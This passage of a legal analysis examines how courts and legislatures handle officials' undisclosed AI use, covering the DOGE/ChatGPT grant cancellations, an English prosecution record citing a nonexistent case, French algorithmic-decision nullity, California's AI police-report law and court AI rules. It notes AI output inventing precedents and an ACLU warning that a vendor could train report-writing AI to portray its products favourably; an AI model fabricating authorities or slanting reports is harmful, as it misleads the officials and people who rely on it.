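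DOGE's final lists had about 1,477 grants to cancel and about 40 to keep. DOGE listed 1,057 grants for cancellation because of a supposed link to DEI, and the others because the Biden administration had awarded them. Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the NEH staff's ratings, so ChatGPT was not responsible for all 1,057. McMahon did not count how many grants were on the list only because of ChatGPT.

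### Who checked the answers

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the lists. He later called them an "intermediary step", but the government could not name any grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read any of the grant applications.

The law gives power over NEH grants to the agency's chair, and Michael McDonald was then acting chair. He received the list with a one-line "DEI Rationale" for each grant, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of the rationales. He still noticed that some made no sense. On 1 April he emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if its rationale showed no DEI component, and added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. On 2 April Fox sent most of the cancellations from an email address outside the agency, with McDonald's typed name as the signature.

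The secret use of AI most directly misled McDonald, the official whose name was on the decision. He testified that he did not think AI was suitable for choosing grants to cancel, so he might have objected more strongly if he had known. Stronger objections probably would not have saved the grants, because DOGE had already overruled him on the errors he could see.

### What belongs in the administrative record

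The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets US courts set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or unlawful. They decide this from the whole administrative record, which McMahon, quoting an earlier case, defined as everything "directly or indirectly considered by agency decisionmakers". The agency compiles the record itself, and courts normally presume that it is complete.

The government gave McMahon 27 documents, none of which showed who had chosen the grants or by what criteria, or mentioned keyword searches or AI. On 18 December 2025 she ruled that this was not the whole record and ordered the government to hand over internal DOGE data, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Four days later McMahon (2025), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, found that the government had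 not made a good-faith review of the files of everyone involved. She set January deadlines for producing the documents and questioning four officials, according to the Southern District of New York's *The Authors Guild v. NEH* (2026). The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, the first to reveal the use of ChatGPT. In her final judgment McMahon wrote that the government had misrepresented the original record as complete.

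Under her definition, a prompt and its answer belong in the record if a decision-maker relied on them. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington held that documents showing an agency's internal deliberations are ordinarily not part of the record, and an agency could argue that an official's exchange with a chatbot is deliberation of this kind. That would have been hard to argue about Fox's work, because he put ChatGPT's answers into the lists DOGE used to cancel the grants.

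The grantees also benefited because the first record did not explain how anyone had selected the grants, which gave McMahon an obvious reason to order a search. If the NEH had produced a memorandum for each grant that gave reasons without mentioning where they came from, the presumption that the record was complete might have prevented that search.

### Why the government cannot add reasons later

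Courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave when it decided, and government lawyers may not defend it later with new ones. The rule comes from SEC v. Chenery, in which the managers of a utility company had bought shares in it during a reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, relied on court precedents about managers' duties to refuse to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other investors. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that the precedents did not support the order and refused to uphold it on other grounds that the commission might have used. The commission reconsidered, reached the same result for reasons based on its own experience, and won at the Supreme Court in 1947.

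If a US agency relied on precedents that AI had invented, the Chenery rule would sometimes prevent a court from doing what the Andhra Pradesh High Court did, which was to uphold the decision using real cases. The US court could correct a legal error by interpreting the statute itself, but it generally could not supply a new justification for a discretionary decision that depended on the invented cases. The agency would have to decide again, and it could lawfully reach the same result.

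This is still not the automatic nullity that India applies to customs and tax orders. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to consider whether an error did any harm, and the Supreme Court held in 2009 that the challenger normally has to show that it did. A false citation on a side issue would probably not be enough to overturn a decision.

In the humanities case, the letters told grantees that their projects no longer suited the agency's priorities and that they had materially failed to comply with their grant terms. DOGE had not checked whether anyone had complied. In court, the government added that it had been rewarding merit and cutting waste, but McMahon found no evidence that merit had played a meaningful part or that the cancelled projects were wasteful. She gave no weight to McDonald's testimony that he had been "the final decider" because his own email from the time contradicted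 it.

The Chenery rule requires an agency to have given its reason at the time of the decision, but a chatbot can write a reason for each of a thousand decisions in an afternoon, before any of them takes effect. Fox testified that he used ChatGPT "to highlight why this grant may relate to DEI". Reasons produced this way meet the rule's timing requirement even if nobody considered them before deciding. A challenger would have to rely on a different principle, which the Supreme Court applied in Department of Commerce v. New York in 2019. The government had said it wanted to ask about citizenship in the census to help enforce voting rights law, and the court sent the decision back because the evidence showed that this reason was contrived.

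### When officials have to answer questions

To show that ChatGPT's reasons were contrived, grantees had to learn how Fox had used them, but US courts are reluctant to let anyone question officials about their thinking. The reluctance comes from the Morgan cases, a long dispute over the fees that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", so the secretary of agriculture had to consider the evidence personally before setting the fees, though assistants could sift and analyse it for him. The agents then questioned the secretary at length about how much of the evidence he had read and whom he had consulted. In 1941 the court said that he should never have been questioned in this way, because a judge could not be either.

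Under the two rulings, an official must personally consider the evidence, but the people affected are usually not allowed to ask whether the official did. Payalef faced the same problem in Chubut.

But US law has exceptions. In Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe (1971), about a motorway through a park in Memphis, the Supreme Court said that a challenger may question officials after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. It said questioning may also be allowed if the officials gave no formal explanation at the time and their decision can't be reviewed any other way. The humanities grantees had evidence of both problems. Courts still protect the most senior officials. In the census case, the Supreme Court blocked questioning of the commerce secretary, though other officials testified.

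Testimony from Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and McDonald's successor, Adam Wolfson, was valuable because it revealed what people had failed to do, which the spreadsheets could not show. The files contained the prompt and the replies, but the testimony established that Fox had not defined DEI, that he and Cavanaugh had not read the applications, and that McDonald had not known about the use of ChatGPT. Most of this concerned conduct, and asking officials about their conduct is easier to justify than asking how they weighed the evidence. In March 2026 McMahon also let the scholarly groups repost videos of the testimony online because it concerned public officials acting in their official capacities, according to Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

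Some evidence was lost because the officials had used Signal, a messaging app, with messages set to delete themselves. McMahon criticised this but refused to impose sanctions, since the grantees had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to keep them out of the lawsuit. A challenger with a weaker case could more easily show that losing messages had harmed its case. But without proof that someone meant to keep them out of the lawsuit, a federal judge may not presume that the messages were unfavourable to the government.

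### Whether ChatGPT mattered to the ruling

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds, and none of them was that officials had used AI or kept quiet about it.

The first was that DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants. Congress had given authority over them to the NEH's chair, and DOGE was only supposed to advise. This resembles improper delegation, but the decision had passed to Fox and Cavanaugh, not to a machine. The result would have been the same if they had gone through the grants by hand.

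She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by withdrawing money from projects because it disliked the views it saw in them or the administration that had funded them. This holding did not depend on ChatGPT either. In July 2025, months before the government revealed how Fox had made his lists, the *NEH Order* (2025) found that the grantees were likely to win on this point. At that stage McMahon did not think the grantees had shown that DOGE lacked authority, but she changed her mind after seeing documents and testimony about who had really made the decisions.

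AI contributed most to the third ground, unequal treatment by race, religion and sex. In hundreds of cases, ChatGPT's explanation showed that it had flagged a grant solely because of such a characteristic. It flagged a discussion series about Chinese American veterans but cleared one for veterans and their neighbours in West Texas. Officials rarely write down that they are cancelling something because of race, so these explanations are unusually direct evidence. But Fox's keyword list was also evidence of unequal treatment, and he defended ChatGPT's answers when questioned. He agreed that a documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI because "it's focused on a singular race".

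The government argued that ChatGPT had made any such distinctions and that officials had not. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own. This is the judgment's only legal point specifically about AI, and it will help later challengers because an agency cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its software. The point has limits, because Fox agreed with the answers he was asked about and ChatGPT's output included reasons. Challengers would have much less evidence if a model took race into account and its output didn't show it.

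McMahon did not decide whether cancelling grants based on unchecked one-line answers was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. Recent Supreme Court emergency orders had made it uncertain whether her court could hear that claim in a dispute over grants, and the grantees did not need it. Their argument would have been strong, because an agency must examine the relevant information and explain its decision, and Fox had shown ChatGPT only a brief description of each project.

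The government had to withdraw the letters and is barred from canceling the grants again on the same grounds. McMahon did not order the government to pay. Grantees may have to sue separately for the money in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government.

### The prosecution record with a nonexistent case

A decision can also stand when the official's own reasons cite an invented authority, as happened in an English case. The Crown Prosecution Service, which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, was prosecuting a boy for allegedly raping his seven-year-old sister when he was 11. On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, decided to continue the case, and a chief crown prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's side asked the High Court to review it.

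EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) reports that the written record of the decision cited a 2024 Court of Appeal case three times, and that both sides agreed the case did not exist. Its reference number, 3529, should have raised suspicion, since that court issues far fewer criminal judgments in a year. In October Dhillon said she had meant to cite R v JTB, a real ruling from 2009. In that case the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that children aged 10 to 13 could no longer escape conviction by arguing that they were too young to understand that what they did was seriously wrong.

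The two judges found Dhillon's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held on 29 October that it did not affect the outcome. The challengers had tried to add a complaint that the law the record attributed to the false case was wrong, but the court refused because the complaint was not arguable. The judges also rejected two other grounds. English courts are generally slow to stop a prosecution because defendants can raise their objections at trial, and this boy's trial was only eight days away.

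This is close to the Andhra Pradesh High Court's materiality test and has the same weakness. Dhillon may have continued the prosecution partly because she thought a recent appeal ruling supported her, and a court that checks only the law cannot tell whether she did. The risk seems modest if the real ruling supports the same point. Under the Indian Supreme Court's rule, a prosecutor would probably have had to decide again. An American court applying Chenery to an agency would also have hesitated to accept an authority the official supplied six months later, though US courts hardly ever review decisions to prosecute.

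The judgment does not mention AI, and the Crown Prosecution Service said only that the error had arisen during legal research on the internet and that it had since corrected it. The Guardian reported that an internet search may have shown Dhillon an AI-generated summary containing the false reference. If so, she may have relied on AI without choosing to or noticing. A duty to disclose AI use would do little in such a case, as would the service's own policy that a trained person should check AI output, because people can follow those rules only if they recognise the output as AI's. The lesson the service drew, to take case law from trusted sources, can be followed without recognising AI output.

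It was the second known case in which the service's prosecutors had cited nonexistent authorities that may have come from AI. The other was an extradition appeal by two Romanian nationals.

### Asking before suing

Both challenges depended on evidence of AI use in the official papers. People who only suspect that AI helped to refuse their claim have less proof. In the Canadian Chinook cases, the courts accepted evidence that an officer had made the decision, though applicants can seldom test it.

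Freedom of information law offers another way to find out whether officials used AI. Tom Elsbury, a British specialist in tax relief for research and development, suspected that tax officers were using AI tools when they questioned and rejected companies' claims. He asked HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, which refused to confirm or deny that it held any relevant information, arguing that an answer could make it harder to collect tax. The Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, accepted this. In Elsbury v Information Commissioner (2025), a tribunal disagreed and ordered the authority to say whether it held the information. The judges thought that secrecy could damage taxpayers' trust.

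The ruling did not reverse any tax decision. A general answer about a department's tools would not prove that an officer had used one on a particular claim, but it would give a company a reason to ask about its own file while it can still appeal. The humanities grantees had to sue, and they learned about ChatGPT only after a judge had found that the government had not searched for documents in good faith.

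## The French rule that voids an algorithmic decision if its use is not disclosed

French law requires a government body that uses an algorithm to decide something about a person to say so in the decision. Since 1 July 2020, a decision made by an algorithm alone has been void if this notice is missing, and the person affected does not have to show that the algorithm made a mistake or that the omission caused harm. The appeal judges in Esquel had no such rule and had to derive a duty to disclose from general principles. But the French sanction covers few of the ways officials now use AI, and no known annulment is based on it.

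### The notice and the nullity

The duty to give notice comes from a 2016 law on digital government, which added article L. 311-3-1 to the code on relations between the public and the administration. The duty applies to any individual decision that an administration takes "sur le fondement d'un traitement algorithmique" (on the basis of algorithmic processing), whether the processing uses AI or a simple formula for calculating tax. Companies and associations are also entitled to the notice, according to government guidance in data.gouv.fr's *Les algorithmes publics*. The Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017) requires the notice to state the purpose of the processing.

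A person who receives the notice can then ask how the algorithm works. Etalab's *Webinaire algorithmes* (2020), a presentation by the government's open-data team, lists four details that officials must supply on request:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- which data it processed, and where they came from;
- the parameters and their weights, as applied to that person's situation;
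- the operations the algorithm carried out.

The question of how far the algorithm contributed makes sense only if the article covers decisions that people and algorithms make together.

The sanction for omitting the notice is in article 47 of the 1978 data protection law, not in article L. 311-3-1. Article 47 generally forbids decisions that seriously affect a person if they are based solely on automated processing of personal data, but it makes an exception for individual administrative decisions. These must carry the notice "à peine de nullité" (on pain of nullity). Etalab told administrations that the nullity rule would apply from 1 July 2020.

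Parliament chose this narrow sanction deliberately. In 2018, senators proposed adding "à peine de nullité" (on pain of nullity) to article L. 311-3-1 itself (Sénat, *Aperçu de l'amendement*, 2022), which would have extended the sanction to partly automated decisions. The government moved the sanction to the data protection law, arguing in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 10* (2018) that the notice is a substantial guarantee only when the algorithm decides alone. This assumes that a human who takes part in a decision protects the person affected, which is reasonable if the official studies the file but not if the official approves whatever the software suggests.

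### What the Constitutional Council required

Senators challenged the 2018 law before the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation. They argued that officials would stop judging individual cases and, with self-learning algorithms, would not know which rules they had applied. The Council upheld the provision in decision 2018-765 DC because the algorithm may only apply rules and criteria that the administration has set in advance (Conseil constitutionnel, 2018).

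It also held that an administration may rely on an algorithm alone only under three conditions. First, the administration must give the notice and, on request, an explanation. If officials cannot explain how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret, they may not use it as the sole basis for a decision. Second, the decision must be open to appeal within the administration, and the official who answers the appeal may not rely exclusively on the algorithm. If the dispute reaches a court, the judge can demand the algorithm's characteristics. Third, the algorithm must not process sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions.

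Officials must also control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected, "in detail and in an intelligible form" ("en détail et sous une forme intelligible"), how it handled their case. The Council concluded that officials may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules unless they control and approve the changes.

The Council's conditions would be hard for a language model to meet, though the Council was not discussing chatbots. The ban on self-revising algorithms may not apply directly, because a model does not normally change its own settings while people use it, but a provider can replace the model without asking the officials who use it. More importantly, the model's criteria come from its training, and nobody at the agency set them in advance. Justin Fox could not have explained how ChatGPT decided which humanities grants related to DEI,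 because he had not defined the term. A French agency that let a chatbot decide alone in this way would probably be acting unlawfully even if every letter carried the notice.

### One annulment in 163 judgments

*L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of how the rule works. It collects the 163 judgments found in the administrative courts' public database that cited article L. 311-3-1 between June 2022 and August 2024. Of these, 161 concerned welfare benefits, mostly demands that people repay money they had received. Pierre-Henry Desfarges, a lawyer who had worked on technology cases before specialising in benefits, represented the claimant in 90% of them. The total therefore reflects one lawyer's interests more than the number of decisions that lacked a notice.

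Only one court annulled a decision because the notice of algorithmic use was missing. The family benefits office of Hauts-de-Seine, near Paris, had told a woman to repay housing benefit. She said the decision rested on an algorithmic formula, and the office did not deny it. The administrative court of Cergy-Pontoise reasoned that an inspector's investigation does not rule out the use of a formula as well. On 6 December 2022, it held that the missing notice was a defect of form that made the demand unlawful.

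The court relied on the duty to give notice, and a human inspector had taken part, so this was not an application of the automatic nullity. It was also an isolated success. The following day the same court rejected the same argument in another benefits case because the decision followed an inspector's investigation. In January 2023 it rejected the argument again because the claimant had offered no evidence that an algorithm was involved. The successful claimant probably won because the office did not deny the allegation.

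The database is incomplete, so the study may have missed an annulment, and courts may have annulled other decisions since 2024. Even so, the missing notice seldom decides cases. Claimants won about two in five of the cases for other reasons, according to the study's list of outcomes.

### Why the argument usually fails

French family benefits offices use a risk score to choose which recipients to investigate. Desfarges's clients argued that a demand for repayment was based on the score, since there would have been no investigation without it. Most courts held that the algorithm was not the basis of the demand, because it selected the person but an inspector then established the facts.

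In five cases the judges also faulted the claimant for not proving that an algorithm had been used. Ducros and colleagues point out that this defeats the purpose of the notice, which exists because the person cannot otherwise know about the algorithm. It also conflicts with a general rule of French administrative courts that a judge may not require a party to produce evidence that only the other party can have. Such a rule would have helped LaPaglia in California, who could not see his arbitrator's files.

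In another 37 judgments, courts treated the notice as a formality that only helps people request information, so its absence could not make the decision unlawful. That reading is hard to reconcile with the article's history. The Senate insisted on the notice in 2016, against the government's wishes, because people would never use a right to ask about an algorithm they had not heard of.

Appeals within the administration create a further obstacle. For some benefits, a person must appeal to the administration before going to court, and the answer legally replaces the original decision. In September 2022 the administrative court of Montpellier held that a claimant could therefore no longer complain that the original decision lacked a notice. If courts applied this reasoning to fully automated decisions, the appeal that the Constitutional Council required as a safeguard would also remove the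 defect that makes the decision void. The person would get a human decision, but the agency would face no consequence for leaving out the notice.

### What "solely" automated means after SCHUFA

The French courts' distinction between the score and the final decision became less secure on 7 December 2023, when the EU Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

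The court held that the score was itself an automated decision under article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the result, because the bank did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA had not itself refused the loan. To determine whether a decision is solely automated, a court therefore has to consider both whether a human was involved at the end and whether a machine alone produced a result that largely determined what the human did.

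Since article 47 of the French law applies the same EU article, French courts should interpret it as the EU court did. Ducros and colleagues warn against expecting too much from this, because the EU court treated the score as a decision in its own right, separate from the refusal. They suggest that people in France might do better to challenge their selection for an investigation than the demand for money that follows it. But a court might hold that selection doesn't affect a person seriously enough for the EU article to apply, because an inspector may find nothing wrong, whereas a poor credit score usually ends the application.

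A case before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, may clarify the rule. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that ten more organisations have joined its challenge to the family benefits score and that they want the EU court to rule on it. The national benefits fund published the source code of its current algorithm on 15 January 2026. The claimants were still expecting a spring hearing when the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) appeared.

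### A clerk who uses a chatbot

Most officials' use of generative AI will not trigger the automatic nullity. If a clerk decides to refuse a housing application and then asks a chatbot to put the refusal into polite French, the algorithm is not the basis of the decision, so the clerk probably does not even have to tell the applicant that AI was used.

If the clerk instead asks the chatbot to assess the file and weighs its answer against the documents, the algorithm has contributed to the decision, and the applicant should receive a notice. Omitting the notice does not automatically void the refusal. French courts normally apply a form of materiality test, annulling a decision for a procedural defect only if the defect could have influenced the result or deprived the person of a guarantee. Ducros and colleagues argue that this test does not apply here. Without the notice, they say, the applicant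 cannot obtain the algorithm's rules and so does not have the full reasons for the decision, and French courts do not apply the test to missing reasons. The courts have not adopted this argument.

If the clerk copies the chatbot's recommendation without reading the file, the human involvement is only formal. According to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, human intervention must be "réelle et pas seulement formelle" (real and not merely formal). Together with SCHUFA, this gives the applicant a good argument that the decision was solely automated and therefore void without a notice. To prove it, the applicant would need the clerk's prompts or records showing how long the clerk spent on the file.

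The nullity also covers only automated processing of personal data. If an algorithm rejected a company's claim for tax relief, the company would be entitled to the notice, but a missing notice would automatically void the decision only if the algorithm had also processed personal data.

### Whether to extend the rule to assisted decisions

The main argument for extending the nullity is that administrations ignore a duty that carries no sanction. In December 2020, almost six months after the nullity took effect, the member of parliament Forteza (2020) asked in *Transparence des algorithmes publics* why family benefits offices still seemed to show no notice, although adding one should be technically simple. Her question lapsed in 2022 without an answer. Ducros and colleagues asked public and private bodies about 14 algorithms and received only one positive reply, from the state employment agency.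 The case for strictness is stronger in the public sector because people cannot opt out, as ENA's *Éthique et responsabilité des algorithmes publics* (2020) points out. For example, taxpayers cannot switch to another tax authority the way users can leave Facebook.

Extending the rule to partly automated decisions would also remove the incentive to add a token human. At present, an agency that fails to disclose its algorithm is less likely to have its decision voided if an official clicks "approve" at the end, even if the official never disagrees with the algorithm.

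The strongest objection is that "assisted" has no clear boundary. An official may use AI to correct spelling, translate a letter or search for a precedent. An official may also read an AI summary in search results without noticing that it is one, as may have happened to the British prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case. If any of these uses could void a decision, agencies would protect themselves by printing "AI may have contributed to this decision" on every letter, which would comply with the rule but leave readers unable to tell whether AI had been used.

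Automatic nullity would also be disproportionate to some omissions. One missing line in a template could void thousands of correct decisions, including decisions to grant benefits. The recipients would gain nothing from the sanction and might have to wait for a new decision.

A better extension would cover only cases where an algorithm's output helped settle a point that the person disputes, and would let the agency keep the decision by proving that the output made no difference. Whenever a claimant plausibly alleges that the agency used an algorithm, the agency should have to say whether it did, and the court should treat silence as an admission. The Cergy-Pontoise court did much the same when the benefits office failed to deny using a formula. This shift in the burden of proof would help claimants more than a broader nullity rule, because a court cannot void a decision over an undisclosed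 algorithm until it accepts that one was used.

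## Records that would show how an AI-assisted decision was made

Many disputes over hidden AI use depend on evidence that nobody produced. Michel Jeanniot's drafts in Quebec and Carlos Richeri's conversation with the chatbot in Esquel would have shown how much of the reasoning was their own. Since January 2026, California has required its police to keep some records of this kind.

### What California requires of police reports

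A police report is not a decision a court can annul, but prosecutors use it to decide whether to charge someone, and many defendants plead guilty without challenging it at trial. In a California State Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association complained that police narratives often "become the default truth" even when they contain errors.

Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, added section 13663 to the state's Penal Code. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 524*, an entry in a database of AI laws. When AI writes all or part of an official report, the law imposes four duties:

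- The report must name every AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote it "either fully or in part".
- The officer must sign it to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.
- The police agency must keep the first draft, meaning the text that AI produced on its own, for as long as it keeps the report.
- For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail, a dated record of who did what. It must identify at least the person who used AI and any video or audio footage behind the report.

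Tying these periods to how long the report is kept makes sense, because a convicted person may find grounds for a challenge years later. The law also treats only the signed report as the officer's statement. A defence lawyer can therefore compare it with the AI draft, but cannot treat the draft as the officer's earlier account.

The list omits the officer's instructions to the AI, the version of the model and the edits, so agencies do not have to keep them. An earlier text of the bill, reproduced by LegiPlex, would have required agencies to keep every draft. Anyone can see what changed by comparing the AI's first draft with the signed report, so the intermediate drafts matter little. The instructions matter more because an officer can shape the first draft by telling the AI what to put in it.

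The definition of AI is also narrow, covering systems that write reports from camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. It seems to exclude cases where an officer types rough notes into an ordinary chatbot and pastes the answer into a report. Section 13663 also specifies no consequence for a missing draft or notice, so a defendant would have to persuade a judge that the omission made the report unreliable or the prosecution unfair.

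### Why Axon's software kept no drafts

The bill was largely a response to Draft One, a tool that uses a version of ChatGPT to turn audio from police body cameras into a draft report. It is sold by Axon, which makes the cameras. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, published an investigation based on public records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One did not save its first draft or any later one. The officer edited the text, signed an acknowledgement and copied the result into the police force's own system, and the draft disappeared when the window closed.

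Axon had chosen this design. Its product manager told police at a public discussion that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". A colleague added that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save each version. The comparison is weak because the officer writes everything in a word-processor draft, while the text of a Draft One report may come from the officer or the software. EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" to show he is listening. If the report records that he agreed with the officer, only the first draft can show whether the software or the officer made the mistake.

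EFF also found that disclosure makes other records easier to find. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, put a notice in every report written with Draft One, so it could search for the product's name, and it found more than 3,000 reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, required no notice and said they could not produce a list of such reports. Axon could have produced one, since it told another police force that it tracked internally which reports used the product.

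After the law passed, Axon added a setting that saves first drafts, but an agency could still end up without useful evidence. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the setting is off until an administrator turns it on. It saves the AI's text from before the officer began editing, which is what the law requires, but not the edited versions. Officers may also type or dictate extra details for the software to work into the narrative. The audit trail records that they did so, but the system does not store what they wrote or said.

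An agency can let officers generate a report from their own account alone, without footage. The stored draft would then be a polished version of a statement that no longer exists. Keeping only that draft may still satisfy section 13663, which requires the audit trail to identify the footage used, "if any."

Agencies can also set the system to delete a draft when they delete the recordings behind it. Axon warns against this setting for agencies that keep reports longer than recordings, as many do. If a court order leads an agency to seal part of a case and redact the narrative, the software deletes the whole draft unless someone has saved a copy.

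Axon offers two checks on whether officers read what they sign, and neither is strong evidence of review. One requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words, but moving words around counts as a change. The other inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which the officer must remove. Removing them proves that someone read the page, but not that they compared it with what happened.

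According to the guide, agencies can now list all use of Draft One by all their officers in a single report, which answers one of EFF's complaints. When Newsom signed the bill, EFF welcomed the rule on first drafts because it would let judges, defence lawyers and auditors see which parts the software wrote. Outside researchers will find this harder because California exempts police narratives from public disclosure, as EFF points out in its guide to requesting these records. The people most likely to see a draft are therefore the defendant and the court.

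The record should also include the software version. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that a company selling AI report-writing along with other police technology has an interest in how its products appear in the reports, and could train its AI to omit them or present them favorably. Stanley is warning about an incentive and has not found that any company has done this. But if a company did change its model, investigators would need to know which reports were written before the change and which after, and the name "Draft One" on every page would not show that.

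Some prosecutors have set their own rules for AI use in police narratives. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses all narratives produced with AI, according to EFF. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that the Maricopa County Attorney's Office in Arizona emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use. Prosecutors can enforce such rules without a statute because they can decline to use a narrative that breaks them.

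### What courts record about their own use of AI

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft released for public comment in June, would create many records about AI systems but few about individual decisions. Each court would keep a register of its approved systems, listing their purposes, suppliers, audits and known failures. Staff would audit every system at least once a year, and a separate database would record incidents in which AI caused harm or nearly did. These records would help a litigant show that a tool often invents cases, but not what a judge asked it while deciding a particular dispute, because no clause requires courts to keep prompts or drafts.

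The draft's disclosure rules are more demanding for litigants than for judges. A party who uses AI to prepare a filing must attach a declaration, and the court may then ask which system it was, how much it contributed and how the party checked the result. Courts must tell the parties when an AI tool materially assists with a matter that may affect their case, and must complete their own form. But the draft gives the parties no matching right to ask how the judge checked the output.

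The draft also bans any "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" AI system in a process that may materially affect someone's rights, and lets a person harmed by a banned use apply to the court for a remedy. Hiding the use of AI might therefore become a ground of complaint in itself, which it is not under the court's July ruling on invented precedents. The draft does not make clear whether "undisclosed" means hidden from the parties or missing from the court's register.

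The other clause lets an officer skip checking an AI tool's output if they record their reasons in writing. That record would not be a defence if the output contained an invented precedent, because the July ruling makes such a decision void regardless of why the officer didn't check.

Brazil goes further in recording individual uses but tells the parties less. Under Resolution 615, which the National Council of Justice adopted in March 2025, judges may decide whether to mention in a decision that generative AI helped them write it, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audit. An automatic entry is better evidence than a judge's later recollection, and it exists even if the judge does not disclose the use. But a losing party who does not know about the entry has no reason to ask for it, and the system cannot record a judge's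 use of a chatbot on a private phone.

The 2026 guidelines for Quebec's judges let them use AI to rephrase their own text but not to draft reasons. The rule is clear, but compliance is hard to verify afterwards because a rephrased paragraph and a generated one can look the same. A judge who kept the text as it stood before the AI rephrased it could quickly prove compliance.

### The AI arbitrator

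The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator for small construction disputes produces useful records through its ordinary procedure. Both parties must agree to use it. The system summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties check whether the summaries are accurate before it analyses the dispute. It then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and issues.

The parties' consent answers most of what John LaPaglia argued against Valve, since a party who opted in cannot claim to have expected a human to do the drafting. Their check of the summaries addresses another common complaint, that the decision-maker relied on something the parties never saw. The check also produces evidence early, so a builder who confirmed in May that the summary of its invoices was right will struggle to argue in September that the system misread them.

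However, consent covers only the arrangement as described, which includes a human review. If the arbitrator approved every draft within two minutes, a losing party could argue that the award did not come from the process it had agreed to. The natural evidence would be the first draft, the arbitrator's changes and the time spent.

The design may not transfer easily to other arbitrations or to courts. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* warns against copying India's draft regulations into arbitration, because a court is a single public institution while lawyers, arbitrators and arbitral institutions use AI for different purposes and owe different duties. The same difference limits how far public bodies can borrow from arbitration. A person refused a welfare benefit did not choose the agency and cannot opt out of its software, so the agency needs records that justify the decision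 to that person.

### A benefits refusal, recorded step by step

Suppose a woman applies for help with her rent. The rules exclude anyone with more than 16,000 pounds in savings, not counting compensation for an injury. Her bank statements show 19,400 pounds. The officer reads the file and writes a note saying that her savings are above the limit, so the claim fails unless some of the money is exempt. The officer then gives a language model the statements and the rules, and asks it to draft a refusal letter on that basis.

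The model's draft gives the savings as 19,400 pounds, quotes the right rule and cites a tribunal ruling in support. The officer rechecks the statements and notices that 2,000 pounds came from an injury claim, which leaves 17,400 pounds, still too much. The officer corrects the figure, looks for the tribunal ruling, cannot find it, deletes it and signs the letter.

The table lists what the agency should keep and which kind of challenge each item would answer.

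| Item | What the record contains here | Challenge it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Product, model version and any standing instructions from the agency | That the software was faulty or biased |
| Prompt | The request for a letter refusing the claim because of savings | That the model chose the outcome |
| Sources | The application, the bank statements and the rules in force that day | That the agency relied on material the applicant never saw |
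| First draft | The model's letter, including the wrong figure and the invented ruling | That nobody can tell who wrote the reasons |
| Human edits | The new figure and the deleted citation | That nobody reviewed the draft |
| Citation checks | The rule as copied from the official source, and the failed search for the ruling | That the reasons rely on invented law |
| Time | Note at 10:05, draft at 10:20, signature at 10:55 | That the reasons came after the decision, or that the officer only clicked "approve" |
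| Officer's own reasons | The note written before the prompt, and a line explaining the change to 17,400 pounds | That the officer delegated the decision, or that the stated reasons are not the real ones |

The officer's own note is the most useful record if it was written before the AI produced any text. The decisions of Peter Reynolds in South Africa and Juan Manuel Padilla in Colombia survived partly because the courts accepted that each had made up his mind before the assistant or chatbot wrote anything, which a dated three-line note would have proved.

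The time entries are better evidence that an officer did not review a letter than that the officer did. An officer who signs a four-page letter 40 seconds after the model produces it has almost certainly not read it. A gap of 35 minutes shows only that the officer had time to review it. The corrected figure is much better evidence of review, because the officer could only have found it by going back to the bank statements.

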